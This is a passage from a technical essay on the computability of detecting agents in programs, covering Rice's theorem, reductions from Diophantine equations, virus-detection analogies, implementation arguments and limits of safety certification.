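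A numerical score with a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. Under the formula of Orseau and colleagues, for example, the probability of an agent is above 99% once the mouse has followed the cheese to the far end of the corridor and back three times, 24 moves in all. We can compute this score for any given walk. But whether some sequence of actions raises the score above 99% depends on the program's whole behaviour. Such a sequence exists for the corridor program but not for Silent, so Rice's theorem applies.

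### A search that may start an agent

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on T having the property whenever its outputs match Model's. This fails for structural properties, some of which are easy to decide. For example, containing a subtraction instruction is a non-trivial property, and an algorithm can check for it by reading the program's text. "Some part of the computation is an agent" is also structural if it distinguishes the planner from the lookup table, so Rice's theorem doesn't show whether it is decidable.

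A direct reduction shows that no algorithm can decide the question for every program. For any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, we can write a program that searches for an integer solution. In this example, it tries all 27 triples of integers between −1 and 1, then all 125 between −2 and 2, and so on, so it eventually reaches every triple. If it finds a solution, it starts the planner mouse. If there is no solution, it searches forever and never runs the mouse's code.

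This program runs an agent if and only if the equation has an integer solution. We can write such a program for any polynomial equation, with any number of unknowns. A detector that was right about all of these programs would therefore decide whether each equation has an integer solution. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that does this. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, completed a proof that no such procedure exists. They showed that for every program we can write a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program halts, so a procedure for equations would solve the halting problem.

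Individual equations can be easy or hard. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 4 has no solution, because a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of these remainders add up to a number that leaves a remainder of 4. A detector that uses this argument can report that the mouse will never start. If the 4 is replaced by 42, the remainders don't rule out a solution, and mathematicians searched for decades before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one in 2019. Its three numbers have 17 digits each. The program above would test about 4 × 10⁵¹ triples before starting its mouse.

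The first stage uses a polynomial search instead of an arbitrary program because it must not contain an agent itself. Evans faces the same problem with viruses. His reduction runs an arbitrary program P and then infects a file, so the combination is a virus if P stops. But P may already be a virus that never stops. A correct detector would then classify the combination as a virus, and the reduction would wrongly conclude that P stops. Evans fixes this by redirecting P's writes to a temporary copy of the files and deleting the copy afterwards. This works because being a virus depends on what a program does to other programs. It would not work for agents under a structural criterion, since a mouse whose moves go into a temporary file still compares its moves and picks one.

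Franco and Gershenson use a reduction with the same structure for AI agents that can run programs. Their agent runs a program p and requests a dangerous program q only if p finishes. They define danger by behaviour, so p only has to lie outside the class of dangerous behaviours, and it can be an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives as data. An interpreter would be a poor first stage for agent detection because the program it receives might itself contain an agent, such as a simulated mouse. The polynomial search avoids this problem because only the equation changes, and the program only multiplies, adds, compares the result with zero and moves on to the next numbers.

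The proof still assumes that the criterion doesn't count this arithmetic as an agent. If it does, on the grounds that a search for a solution has a goal, the same proof applies to a narrower question, such as whether the program ever runs an agent that wants cheese. The assumption also excludes criteria that accept any interpretation of a computation's states, because a long series of multiplications could count as a mouse under some interpretation.

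Small changes to the program show that locating an agent and identifying its goal are also undecidable. Suppose the program starts with two mice, a planner in one corridor and a lookup table in another, and swaps their code if it finds a solution to the equation. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether the second corridor ever contains the planner. Or suppose the program starts with one planner that always goes right, and changes its goal to "go to the cheese" if it finds a solution. No algorithm can then decide for every equation whether the planner ever has that goal.

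### Programs that always produce the next observation

The programs considered so far may stay silent for a long time, or forever. This is strange for an environment program, which is meant to return an observation for every action. The difficulty might disappear if every program had to keep producing observations.

The search can run in the background, so no one has to wait for it to end. After each action, the program tests one more triple and then returns an observation, which takes a limited amount of work. Until the program finds a solution, the observation is always 0, as if the mouse were asleep in its cell. After that, the mouse moves. Franco and Gershenson use the same method for an agent with an ever-growing record of its past. At round k, the agent simulates another program for k steps. If that program has stopped by then, the agent makes a dangerous request. Otherwise, it makes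 a harmless one and continues.

Requiring constant output makes some behavioural questions decidable. For example, "Does the mouse move to cell 1 when the first action puts cheese in cell 3?" is a non-trivial behavioural question that an algorithm can settle by running the program for one action. For programs that might be silent forever, Rice's theorem makes even this question undecidable. "Does the mouse ever start heading for the cheese?" remains undecidable even with constant output, because it covers an unlimited number of actions and the answer for the background-search program depends on the equation.

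The structural question can be undecidable even when a program's behaviour is completely known. Suppose the lookup table moves the mouse from the start while the search runs in the background, and the planner takes over if the search succeeds. The planner and the table always make the same moves, so the program computes the same known function whatever the equation. Yet no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether the planner ever runs. Knowing all of a program's outputs, which is more than any observer could learn from data, is therefore not enough to determine whether it runs an agent.

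### A program that does the opposite of the detector's answer

A program can defeat a detector more directly by doing the opposite of what the detector reports. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. The detector is wrong in both cases, since the program does no harm if it is reported as a virus and spreads if it is not.

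The same argument works for agents. Given any detector D, we can write a program that first runs D on the program's own source code. If D outputs "agent", the program prints 0 forever. If D outputs "no agent", the program starts the mouse. D is wrong in both cases, and if it never produces an output, it has failed to decide the question.

This proof constructs a particular program on which a given detector fails, whereas the reduction from polynomial search only shows that the detector must fail on some equation, without identifying which one. Franco and Gershenson prove a strong version for safety predictors. For any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe, they construct an agent whose label is wrong for every input.

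But for structural criteria the argument has a gap, because the program has to run D, and D may itself be an agent. A sophisticated detector might plan which parts of the code to examine and in what order. Any program that runs such a detector contains an agent whatever it does afterwards, so the answer "agent" would be correct and there would be no contradiction. Cohen's proof doesn't have this gap for viruses if the virus detector itself infects nothing, but for structural criteria of agency it rules out only detectors that don't count as agents. The polynomial search also rules out detectors that do count as agents, because it never runs the detector.

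Cohen uses a similar construction to show that no algorithm can always recognise new versions of a known virus. He supposes that an algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, then writes two programs that each run it on the pair. If it answers "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it answers "different", neither prints anything and they behave identically. Either answer is wrong, so a detector can't reliably find agents by checking whether code is equivalent to a reference copy of the mouse. It also can't keep a list of all equivalent programs, because there are infinitely many, and anyone can make another by adding an instruction that never executes.

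### Fox's argument about traits

Several papers apply Rice's theorem to AI systems. In a 2021 paper, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from computability theory that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent or will harm humans. Fox (2024) responds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem often doesn't apply.

Fox distinguishes a property, which is a set of functions, from a trait, which is a set of machines. He calls behavioural traits semantic and structural ones syntactic. Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial behavioural traits. For example, having exactly ten states is a non-trivial structural trait, and an algorithm can decide it by counting the states.

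Fox argues that the traits people care about are probably structural. His example for containment is a machine that writes a secret in its memory, erases it, and computes a harmless output. It computes the same function as a machine that never wrote the secret, but anyone watching its memory could read the secret. He also thinks intelligence and morality depend on speed. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent, and an autonomous bus that computes for too long before a collision may cause the worst outcome. A limit on running time makes a non-trivial trait structural, because every function can be computed more slowly. Fox concludes that it remains open whether these traits are decidable.

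His argument does not affect behavioural criteria for agents. He proves Rice's theorem for behavioural traits and adds that combining several of them with "and" or "or" gives another behavioural trait. A criterion that requires a program to respond like a mouse both to cheese and to a cat is therefore also undecidable, unless it is trivial.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem is not enough to prove structural criteria undecidable, but the polynomial search proves that "runs a planner" is undecidable even though it is structural. The difficulty arises because this criterion depends on execution. A detector can decide whether the mouse's source code appears in a program's text, but no detector can decide for every program whether that code runs, because a program can first search for a solution that may not exist and run the code only if it finds one.

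Fox has a theorem about structural traits. A trait is undecidable if it contains all the machines that compute some function, plus a finite, non-zero number of machines that make it structural. An algorithm that decided such a trait could handle the finitely many exceptions with a table and so decide the behavioural trait that remained, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't cover "runs a planner", because that trait has infinitely many exceptions. A planner mouse has the trait but its lookup-table equivalent doesn't, and adding useless instructions to the planner gives infinitely many more planners like it.

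He also tries to prove that a structural trait can be undecidable, but his proof has a mistake. For each number n, he considers the set of machines that have n states and halt on every input. He assumes that each set is decidable, then derives a contradiction using a single algorithm that works for all n. But having an algorithm for each n doesn't provide one algorithm for all of them. If the alphabet is fixed, a finite table decides each set, because there are only finitely many different machines with n states. The claim is still true, and a small change proves it. One such trait is having an even number of states and halting on every input. It is structural because adding an unused state to a machine removes the trait without affecting the machine's outputs. It is also undecidable, because an algorithm for it could decide whether any given machine halts on every input, after adding an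 unused state if the number of states is odd.

Fox's point about speed does not apply well to agents in environment programs. If the program takes a year to compute each step, the mouse and the cheese slow down together, and the same events happen in the corridor. His secret-writing machine is a better parallel. An environment program could run a mouse for a while, then erase it without ever letting it affect an observation. An observer could not know that the mouse had existed, but a structural criterion might still count it as an agent.

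Adding a time limit would not by itself make a criterion decidable either. A program could, on an input of length n, test the first n candidate solutions of an equation and run for 2ⁿ extra steps if one of them works. If the limit allows n tests but not 2ⁿ steps, the program always meets it only if the equation has no solution. Fixing the total number of steps in advance does avoid this problem, because an algorithm can then run the program to the end.

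In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence by performance on a distribution of tasks and argues that no computable procedure can certify it without errors or omissions. He calls it a semantic predicate, one that depends only on inputs and outputs. But his definition also gives the agent budgets for computation, memory and time, and two programs with the same outputs can use different amounts of each. If the budgets are part of the property, it is structural in Fox's sense, and proving it undecidable takes more than Rice's theorem.

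### What the proofs leave open

None of this prevents anyone from settling the question for a particular program. Fox notes that Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all functions, but mathematicians can still prove things about particular ones. The remainder argument for x³ + y³ + z³ = 4 is such a proof. An algorithm also exists for any finite collection of programs, because it can look up the right answers in a table. Franco and Gershenson point out that a correct table of dangerous programs exists for every maximum program length, but no algorithm can produce the tables for all lengths.

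Restricting the class of programs can also make the question decidable. Evans mentions programs without backward jumps, which always finish because they execute each instruction at most once. Programs with a fixed, finite memory must eventually stop or repeat a configuration, so watching for repetitions works for them in principle. Whether a restriction is realistic depends on where the programs come from. Fox quotes Stuart Russell's remark that the task is not to control a machine that might as well have arrived from outer space, since people decide what goes into the machines they build. This is only partly true of a learned world model, because the designers choose which class of programs the learner may search, but the data determine which program it picks.

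The last possibility is to accept approximate answers, but any detector will still be badly wrong about some programs or fail to answer. Suppose a criterion gives every program that only searches a score below 0.1 and every program that eventually starts the mouse a score above 0.9. An algorithm that always came within 0.3 of the right score would put the first kind below 0.4 and the second above 0.6. It would therefore distinguish the two kinds every time, which no algorithm can do.

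Any detector must also fail on infinitely many programs. If it failed on only a thousand, adding a table of the right answers for those thousand would make it perfect. But the failures may still be rare among the programs people want to examine. Cohen suggested accepting false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch many real ones.

A detector can avoid all wrong answers if it may answer "don't know". For programs that search for a solution of x³ + y³ + z³ = k, it could test the first thousand triples and then check the remainders. It would answer "agent" for k = 3, after finding 1, 1, 1 in the first round, and "no agent" for k = 4. For k = 42, it would answer "don't know", although the program does eventually start its mouse. Better mathematics would reduce the number of such cases but could never eliminate them. As Franco and Gershenson show for safety certificates, any method that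 never certifies an unsafe agent must fail to certify some agent that only repeats one harmless request.

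## What running the program can confirm or refute

A detector that can't settle every case can still run a program and monitor the run. How much this reveals depends on the question. Suppose a checker can examine any finite stretch of a run and determine whether an agent is active in it. For the mouse, it could look for steps that compare the distances after each possible move. Suppose also that the observer always puts the cheese in cell 4, so each program has only one run. A(t) means that the checker finds an agent at step t.

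### Four questions about an endless run

| Question | In symbols | Class | What watching can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an agent ever appear? | There is a t with A(t) | Σ1 | A yes, but not every no |
| Is the run free of agents for ever? | For every t, not A(t) | Π1 | A no, but not every yes |
| Is an agent always present from some time on? | There is an s such that A(t) holds for every t ≥ s | Σ2 | Neither answer in general |
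| Do agents keep appearing without end? | For every s there is a t ≥ s with A(t) | Π2 | Neither answer in general |

The classes belong to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by their logical form. A Σ question begins with "there is" and a Π question with "for every". The number after the letter starts at 1 and goes up by 1 each time the question switches from one phrase to the other.

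If the mouse chooses a move in the first thousand steps, an agent has appeared, and nothing later can change that. Running the program cannot always confirm that no agent will ever appear. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks whether 4, 6, 8 and so on are each the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds an exception. If we replace the forbidden act with starting the mouse, the run is free of agents exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but there could be one further on. A detector can still confirm that no agent will appear if the program stops or repeats a configuration before one appears. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) explains that the difficult runs are those that do neither.

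Two programs show that no procedure can confirm every yes answer to the Σ2 or Π2 question, or every no answer. The first program runs the mouse from the start while it searches for a solution to an equation, and erases the mouse if it finds one. The mouse therefore stays for ever, and agents keep appearing, exactly when the equation has no solution. The second program starts the mouse only if it finds a solution, then lets it run for ever, so the answer to both questions is no exactly when there is no solution. A procedure that confirmed every yes, applied to the first program, would confirm that an equation has no solution whenever it has none. A procedure that confirmed every no would do the same when applied to the second. Running either procedure alongside the search would decide whether any given equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

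A detector can at least count how many times an agent disappears. This count stops rising once an agent is present for good, but an observer can't tell whether it has stopped. The detector can also count appearances, and that count grows without limit if agents keep appearing. Asking whether agents keep appearing has the same form as Alan Turing's original question about machines, which was whether they print digits forever.

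A proof can sometimes settle a question about a program that running it cannot. Suppose a program wakes the mouse for a hundred steps each time it reaches a prime number. Even a record of the mouse's first billion appearances would not establish that it will always wake again, but this follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

### When the check never finishes

The checker must be able to decide whether each finite stretch contains an agent, and it can't always do this if the score uses Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a stretch contains an agent if Kosoy's score, g − K(U), is above 100 for some goal U. If g is 150 for one goal and the shortest description of that goal found so far has 60 bits, the score is at least 90. If a search later finds a 45-bit description, the score is at least 105 and the checker can report an agent. Until then, it can't report that there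 is none.

With this score, "Does an agent ever appear?" remains semi-decidable, because an algorithm can search through times and short descriptions together. "Do agents keep appearing?" also stays in its class. But "Is an agent always present from some time on?" rises to Σ3, because it now requires a time after which, for every later step, there is a short enough description.

A criterion is harder to confirm if it requires something to be hard to describe. Kosoy's earlier definition is an example, since it requires every policy that does as well as the agent's to take many more bits to describe than the goal. An algorithm can list all strings that have short descriptions, but *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) gives a short proof that no algorithm can list infinitely many strings that don't. Suppose an algorithm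 could list infinitely many strings that don't compress to less than half their length. Then "the first string on the list with more than two million bits" would describe a string that needs at least a million bits. But this description takes only a fixed search routine and about 20 bits for the number, which is a contradiction. A correct checker can therefore certify only finitely many strings as hard to compress. If an agent has to pass such a test, even "Does an agent ever appear?" becomes a Σ2 question, and running the program can't be relied on to confirm that one does.

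### What a finite record can settle

Rice's theorem rules out deciding any non-trivial behavioural property, and the Rice–Shapiro theorem describes the semi-decidable ones, which an algorithm can confirm whenever a program has them. It treats a program's behaviour as a list of inputs and answers, leaving out any input the program never answers. A program has a semi-decidable property exactly when some finite part of its list has that property. "Moves right when the cheese is in cell 3" is semi-decidable because one entry is enough to confirm it, but "gives an answer for every cheese position in an endless corridor" is not, because no finite part of the list covers every position.

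The proof has two halves, and both use the search for a solution to an equation.

1. Extra answers can't remove the property. Suppose program F has it, but G, which gives all of F's answers and some more, does not. Write a program that gives F's answers and adds the rest of G's if the search succeeds. This program has the property exactly when there is no solution.
2. A finite part must be enough. Suppose F has the property but no finite part of its list does. Write a program that, on input n, tests the first n candidate solutions and gives F's answer only if none of them works. If there is a solution, only finitely many answers remain. The program again has the property exactly when there is no solution.

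In both cases, confirming the property would confirm that the equation has no solution, and no algorithm can confirm this for every equation that has none.

An algorithm can therefore confirm at most one side of a behavioural criterion, either that programs meet it or that they don't. The program Silent never outputs anything, so its list is empty and every other program's list extends it. If an algorithm could confirm a property that Silent has, every program would have that property. Since a silent program doesn't behave like an agent, a detector may be able to confirm agent-like behaviour, but no detector can confirm its absence in every program that lacks it.

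Pérez-Acle proves a version for programs that perform visible actions over time. A gatekeeper reads a program's code and may accept or reject it only on finite evidence that a machine can check. Such evidence can confirm a behavioural category exactly when an algorithm can list a set of finite records such that the programs in the category are those whose behaviour continues one of them. The theorem has different consequences for three rules:

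- For "never perform the forbidden action", evidence can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance.
- For "always answer eventually", it can't confirm every case on either side. Any finite record covers only finitely many requests, and a missing answer may merely be late.
- For "publish the same report whichever secret you receive", it can't confirm every case on either side, because a report that has ended looks the same as one that is slow to continue.

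The rule about secrets resembles the question of whether the mouse reacts to the cheese at all. A detector could compare a run that has cheese on the left with one that has cheese on the right. If the program must return an observation after every action, any difference will show up after finitely many observations, so the detector can confirm a reaction, but it can't always confirm that there is none.

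The Rice–Shapiro pattern can also fail for programs that always answer, because a detector may use a program's code as well as its output. In 1958, Richard Friedberg found a property that an algorithm can confirm for any program that prints only zeros, after a number of zeros that depends on the program's code. But no fixed number of zeros guarantees the property for every program that prints that many.

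Adding more rules still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any correct set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rules fail to certify. This program is only a constant amount longer than the code that checks the evidence. It searches for evidence that it is safe and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Correct rules can't certify it, so it searches forever and never performs that action. The same construction works for certificates that a program never runs an agent, using a program that starts the mouse if it finds its own certificate. This version requires that checking certificates does not itself count as running an agent.

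### Whether hard programs are rare

These proofs use specially built programs, so a detector might still be right about nearly all others. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if an algorithm can decide membership on some decidable collection whose share of all cases tends to 100% as the range of cases grows.

For one common kind of Turing machine, an algorithm can decide halting in almost every case. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove this in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, first published in 2006. Their machine has n states and moves along a tape of 0s and 1s that has a left end but no right end. In a randomly chosen machine, each state that it enters for the first time is equally likely to send it left or right. Until it repeats a state, it therefore moves like a random walk that starts at the left end. Such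 a walk eventually falls off the end with probability 1, and about 92% of walks do so within a hundred steps. In a machine with a million states, the chance of repeating a state in those hundred steps is about half a percent. Almost every machine with many states therefore falls off before it repeats a state, so an algorithm that simulates each machine for n steps settles almost every case.

A machine that falls off before repeating a state never uses any part of its program twice, so it can't run a loop, which a mouse that keeps choosing moves would need. Even a useless detector that always returned "no agent" would probably be right about almost all of these machines.

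The argument fails for two-way infinite tapes, which have no end for the head to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov can then settle only about 13.5% of machines by inspection, those with no instruction that leads to the halt state. They call the result's dependence on the machine model unsatisfactory. Whether halting is almost decidable for two-way tapes was still open when Bienvenu and colleagues wrote. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes the one-way result as an example of "an anomaly stealing the result", since nearly all the machines are easy for a reason unrelated to computation. He constructs another example with a version of C++ in which a program stops at once unless the first half of its text is blank.

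*Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* settles halting for every program of up to 84 bits on one register machine. That isn't strong evidence that hard programs are rare, because most of those programs contain no halt instruction, as Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler point out in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*. They study BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Most strings of these symbols have unmatched brackets and aren't valid programs, so including them would make the problem trivially easy. Among valid programs, there is a fixed error rate above zero that every algorithm reaches or exceeds for infinitely many program lengths. But for any error rate above zero, however small, some algorithm does at least that well for infinitely many lengths.

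Valmari gives a simple reason why errors don't disappear in such languages. As in Turing's proof, for any halting tester there is a program that runs the tester on its input and does the opposite of the answer. Every program that halts on the same inputs as this one also defeats the tester when given its own code. In BF, such copies can be made by putting a loop that never executes in front of the original. If the original has m symbols, these copies make up at least 8^(−m−2) of the valid programs of every length from m + 2 up. This lower bound doesn't shrink as programs get longer, but even for an original of only 100 symbols it guarantees an error rate of just about 10⁻⁹². The real error rate may be much higher.

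Optimal languages, which describe every string in nearly the fewest possible bits, are more relevant to detectors that rely on short descriptions. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in these languages no algorithm's error rate for halting tends to zero. The same is true for detecting agents, at least in languages where a short prefix can turn any program p into a search that starts the mouse if and only if p would halt. The search can use a polynomial equation with p as a parameter instead of running p. But if the prefix takes 2,000 bits, the guaranteed minimum error rate shrinks by a factor of about 2^2,000, so it could again be too small to matter.

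Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, show how to calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^(−k) of ever stopping. They assume a computable probability distribution over running times, and any such distribution gives very long times very little probability. With one of their distributions, T is only k steps plus a constant. Taken literally, a program still running after twenty steps plus that constant would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever stopping. This figure follows from the assumed distribution and does not measure how often real programs stop late.

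Another of Calude and Stay's results doesn't need the assumption. If an N-bit program stops, its code also describes its stopping time in about N bits. Most large numbers have no description that short, so N-bit programs can stop at only a small share of late times. This makes a randomly chosen late time unlikely to be a given program's stopping time, but it doesn't make the program unlikely to stop. Calude and Desfontaines (2014), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, turn the result into a halting algorithm with a cut-off time. The waiting times are also far too long to use. For the 3,484-bit program that Calude and Stay cite for Goldbach's conjecture, their threshold is above 2^6,900 steps.

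All these results give equal weight to every program of a given size, but a learner keeps only the programs that fit its data. If the data come from a planet with people on it, programs that run agents may be common among those that fit, even if they are rare among random programs.

### Counting the agents in a world

A detector that confirms agents one by one gives a lower limit on their number. It can confirm that a world contains at least three agents but not, in general, that it contains exactly three, because a fourth may appear later.

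In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about how a reasoner can locate itself in a world, one participant suggested that the number of agents may be undecidable. This seemed natural to them because an agent detector would help to get around arguments in which a program does the opposite of a prediction. But they saw no need for one program that finds every agent, since separate hypotheses could each specify a world and the location of one agent in it.

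Another participant proposed counting only agents that can be found by the same procedure as oneself. A hypothesis has to locate the reasoner to predict its observations, so, they argued, finding the other agents would be decidable too. The first participant replied that there may be no general procedure, only a fixed index for where to look. Solomonoff's method tries every index and discards those that contradict the data. The second participant agreed. Even a general procedure might find the reasoner quickly but run forever when applied elsewhere. Discarding indices also works less well for value learning, because a reasoner can check a guess about its own location against its own observations but has no record of what other people observe.

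The first participant didn't expect the number of agents to be undecidable, at least in worlds with a source of private random bits. This seems wrong without further restrictions. A world program can ignore its random bits, so the program that searches for a solution before starting its mouse is still a counterexample. Giving the random bits to the detector doesn't help. If a randomised detector were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, an ordinary algorithm could find the right answer by trying the detector's possible coin tosses until one answer had more than half the probability. The expectation might hold for a narrower class of worlds in which noise disrupts every long search, but somebody would have to define that class.

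When a world uses its random bits and the checker works on finite stretches, an algorithm can compute lower bounds that approach the probability that an agent appears. It runs the program on every possible sequence of bits and adds up the probabilities of those that produce an agent. It can't in general compute upper bounds that come equally close, because any sequence that hasn't produced an agent yet may still do so.

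## Counting the candidates and narrowing the search

If an environment program has finite memory and stops after a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can in principle test every candidate in it, but the number of candidates makes this difficult. Each candidate consists of a part of the computation and an interpretation of its states, so the detector has to search over both.

### Places in a grid

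If any set of cells could be the agent in a world of 10 by 10 cells, each on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A detector that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. There are far fewer rectangles. Each is bounded by two of the 11 vertical grid lines and two of the 11 horizontal ones, so there are 55 × 55 = 3,025 of them, and the detector could test them all in three microseconds. Of these, 10² + 9² + … + 1² = 385 are squares.

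| Candidates | Number | What the detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of cells | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | Agents that move to other cells |
| Connected sets | At least 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | Also agents in separate pieces, such as a body with a remote controller |
| Rectangles | 3,025 | Also the outlines of L-shaped and ring-shaped agents |
| Squares | 385 | Also long, thin agents |

Requiring the cells to be connected still leaves at least 2⁵⁴ possible sets. The left column and the second, fifth and eighth rows form a connected comb. Another 54 cells touch those three rows, and any selection of them can be added without breaking the connection.

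A rectangle drawn around an L-shaped agent also contains some cells outside the agent. A few idle cells should make little difference to a criterion that depends on what the candidate does. But if the rectangle also contains half of a second agent, the detector may find one muddled agent or none.

There are many more candidates if agents can move. If the candidate can be a different set of cells at each of ten time steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 302 digits. If it is a rectangle of constant size that shifts by at most one cell horizontally and one vertically per step, there are at most 3,025 × 9⁹ possibilities, or about 1.2 × 10¹². This restricted search includes a moving mouse, but not an agent that grows or copies itself to a distant part of the grid.

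Some criteria also require specifying which cells sense and which act. Labelling each cell as sensor, actuator, interior or outside gives 4¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the agent is assumed to be a rectangle with sensors along one side, actuators along the opposite side and at least one line of interior cells between them, there are only 7,920. This restriction misses an animal with eyes all round, and any cell that both senses and acts, as a fingertip does.

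Restricting candidates to certain shapes scales well to large grids. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ rectangles and 3.3 × 10⁸ squares. But these restrictions only make sense if the detector can identify which bits of the program's memory represent which cells. A program may compress its grid, or store a list of objects instead. The detector then needs a map from memory states to states of the world, and there are far more possible maps than shapes.

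### When any system can pass for any agent

Ten cells that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states. A map from these states to one yes-or-no variable, such as "the cheese is on the left", assigns yes or no to each state. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such maps, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, which is far more than the number of sets of cells in the whole grid.

Under many of these maps, programs without agents also appear to contain them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a rule for what follows each one. Chalmers (1996) sets out the construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Because its environment keeps changing, a rock passes through seven different physical states between 12:00 and 12:07, one per minute. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh states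 A and the others B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, just like an automaton that alternates between A and B. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Similarly, we could interpret a program that only counts 0, 1, 2, 3 as a mouse that walks from cell 0 to cell 3.

Chalmers replies that implementing an automaton takes more than going through the right sequence of states once. If the automaton goes from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it must go to a state that maps to B. The same holds for transitions that didn't occur on this run. The rock fails because slightly different weather could have put it in a state that maps to nothing.

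A detector can test such conditions more easily on a program than on a rock, because it can copy the program's memory, change it and run the program again. For example, if the detector moves the cheese, the counting program keeps counting.

But Chalmers also shows that a system needs little to meet his stricter condition. For automata without inputs, it needs a reliable clock and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to. The clock goes through an endless series of distinct states in a fixed order. Each position of the dial gives a separate copy of that series, which can stand for a run from a different starting state.

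Automata with inputs are harder to imitate because their next state depends on the input. The imitator now needs a dial, a record of all its inputs so far, and the same outputs as the automaton. Each possible record is a different physical state, so a map can assign to each one the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a program that prints 0 whatever it receives. If it records its inputs, it also implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and prints 0 either way.

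This makes it hard to tell the planner mouse from the lookup-table mouse. If the lookup table keeps a record of every cheese position, it implements the planner's automaton. A criterion based only on transitions between whole states would therefore be a behavioural criterion for any program that keeps such a record.

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of substates. To implement it, a system must have a separate region for each substate, and each region must change as the automaton's rule requires for every combination of the others. The planner has a separate place for each of the three distances it compares, but the lookup table's record does not.

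Requiring separate regions may also exclude real agents. A program can store the mouse's position m and the cheese's position c as the single number 5m + c. With the mouse in cell 2 and the cheese in cell 4, the number is 14, or 01110 in binary, and no group of bits holds either position alone. A detector that requires separate regions would miss this mouse, although a map that divides by 5 recovers m as the quotient and c as the remainder.

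Brown objects to Chalmers's account in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, arguing that combinatorial-state automata are too powerful without further restrictions because one can perform any computation in a single step. A detector would need to limit what each step can do, for example by letting a substate depend on only a few others. Shagrir objects that even under restrictive theories of implementation, one system could implement several complex automata at once. A value learner that found two agents in the same cells would need a rule for whether to count their preferences once or twice.

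Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what the system would have done in other circumstances. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. A detector can't use traces alone as its criterion, because it would find every agent in every sufficiently long run.

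### Limiting the map

A detector can narrow the search by allowing only maps with short descriptions. About two million maps have descriptions of at most 20 bits, however large the memory is. Pairing them with the 3,025 rectangles gives about 6.3 billion candidates, which a detector could test in about six seconds at a billion per second. Raising the limit by one bit doubles the work, and the detector will miss any agent whose map needs more bits than the limit.

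Requiring a map to have a short description excludes arbitrary maps. The five-cell corridor has 25 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so a map that assigns an arbitrary combination to each of a thousand clock states needs about 4,640 bits to describe. A genuine map might be "the mouse's position is in byte 12 and the cheese's is in byte 13", which stays the same length however long the run is.

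But a short map can also contain the agent. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive integers "implements" any Turing machine if integer N maps to step N of the machine's run. A short description of this map is "run the machine for N steps and report its state". For the lookup-table mouse with a record, the map would be "feed the record to the planner and report what the planner computes", which is barely longer than the planner's own code.

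One response is to require the map to be much shorter than the agent it finds. This allows a longer map for a person, whose description is very long, than for a mouse with a few lines of code. The requirement still fails if the environment program stores the agent's code without running it, because the map can then be as short as "run the code at address 200 on the record".

Limiting the map's computing time also deals with this case. The post similarly suggests judging maps by their computational complexity. The limit has to be shorter than the time the agent needs to make a decision, or the map could compute the decision itself. In the corridor, the limit must be very low because the planner only computes three distances.

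Neural networks have the same problem. To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. They then replace one internal value with the value it takes on another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves that task. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild, for example that no layer loses information about the input.

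Sutter and colleagues showed the problem in practice using language models with random weights. They took an algorithm that works out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and trained a neural network to map between the algorithm and the models. The fit was perfect, even on test examples kept out of the map's training. The models had learned nothing, so good results on new examples did not show that they ran the algorithm. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect fit. But networks may not store everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map may be.

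### Which programs the universe runs

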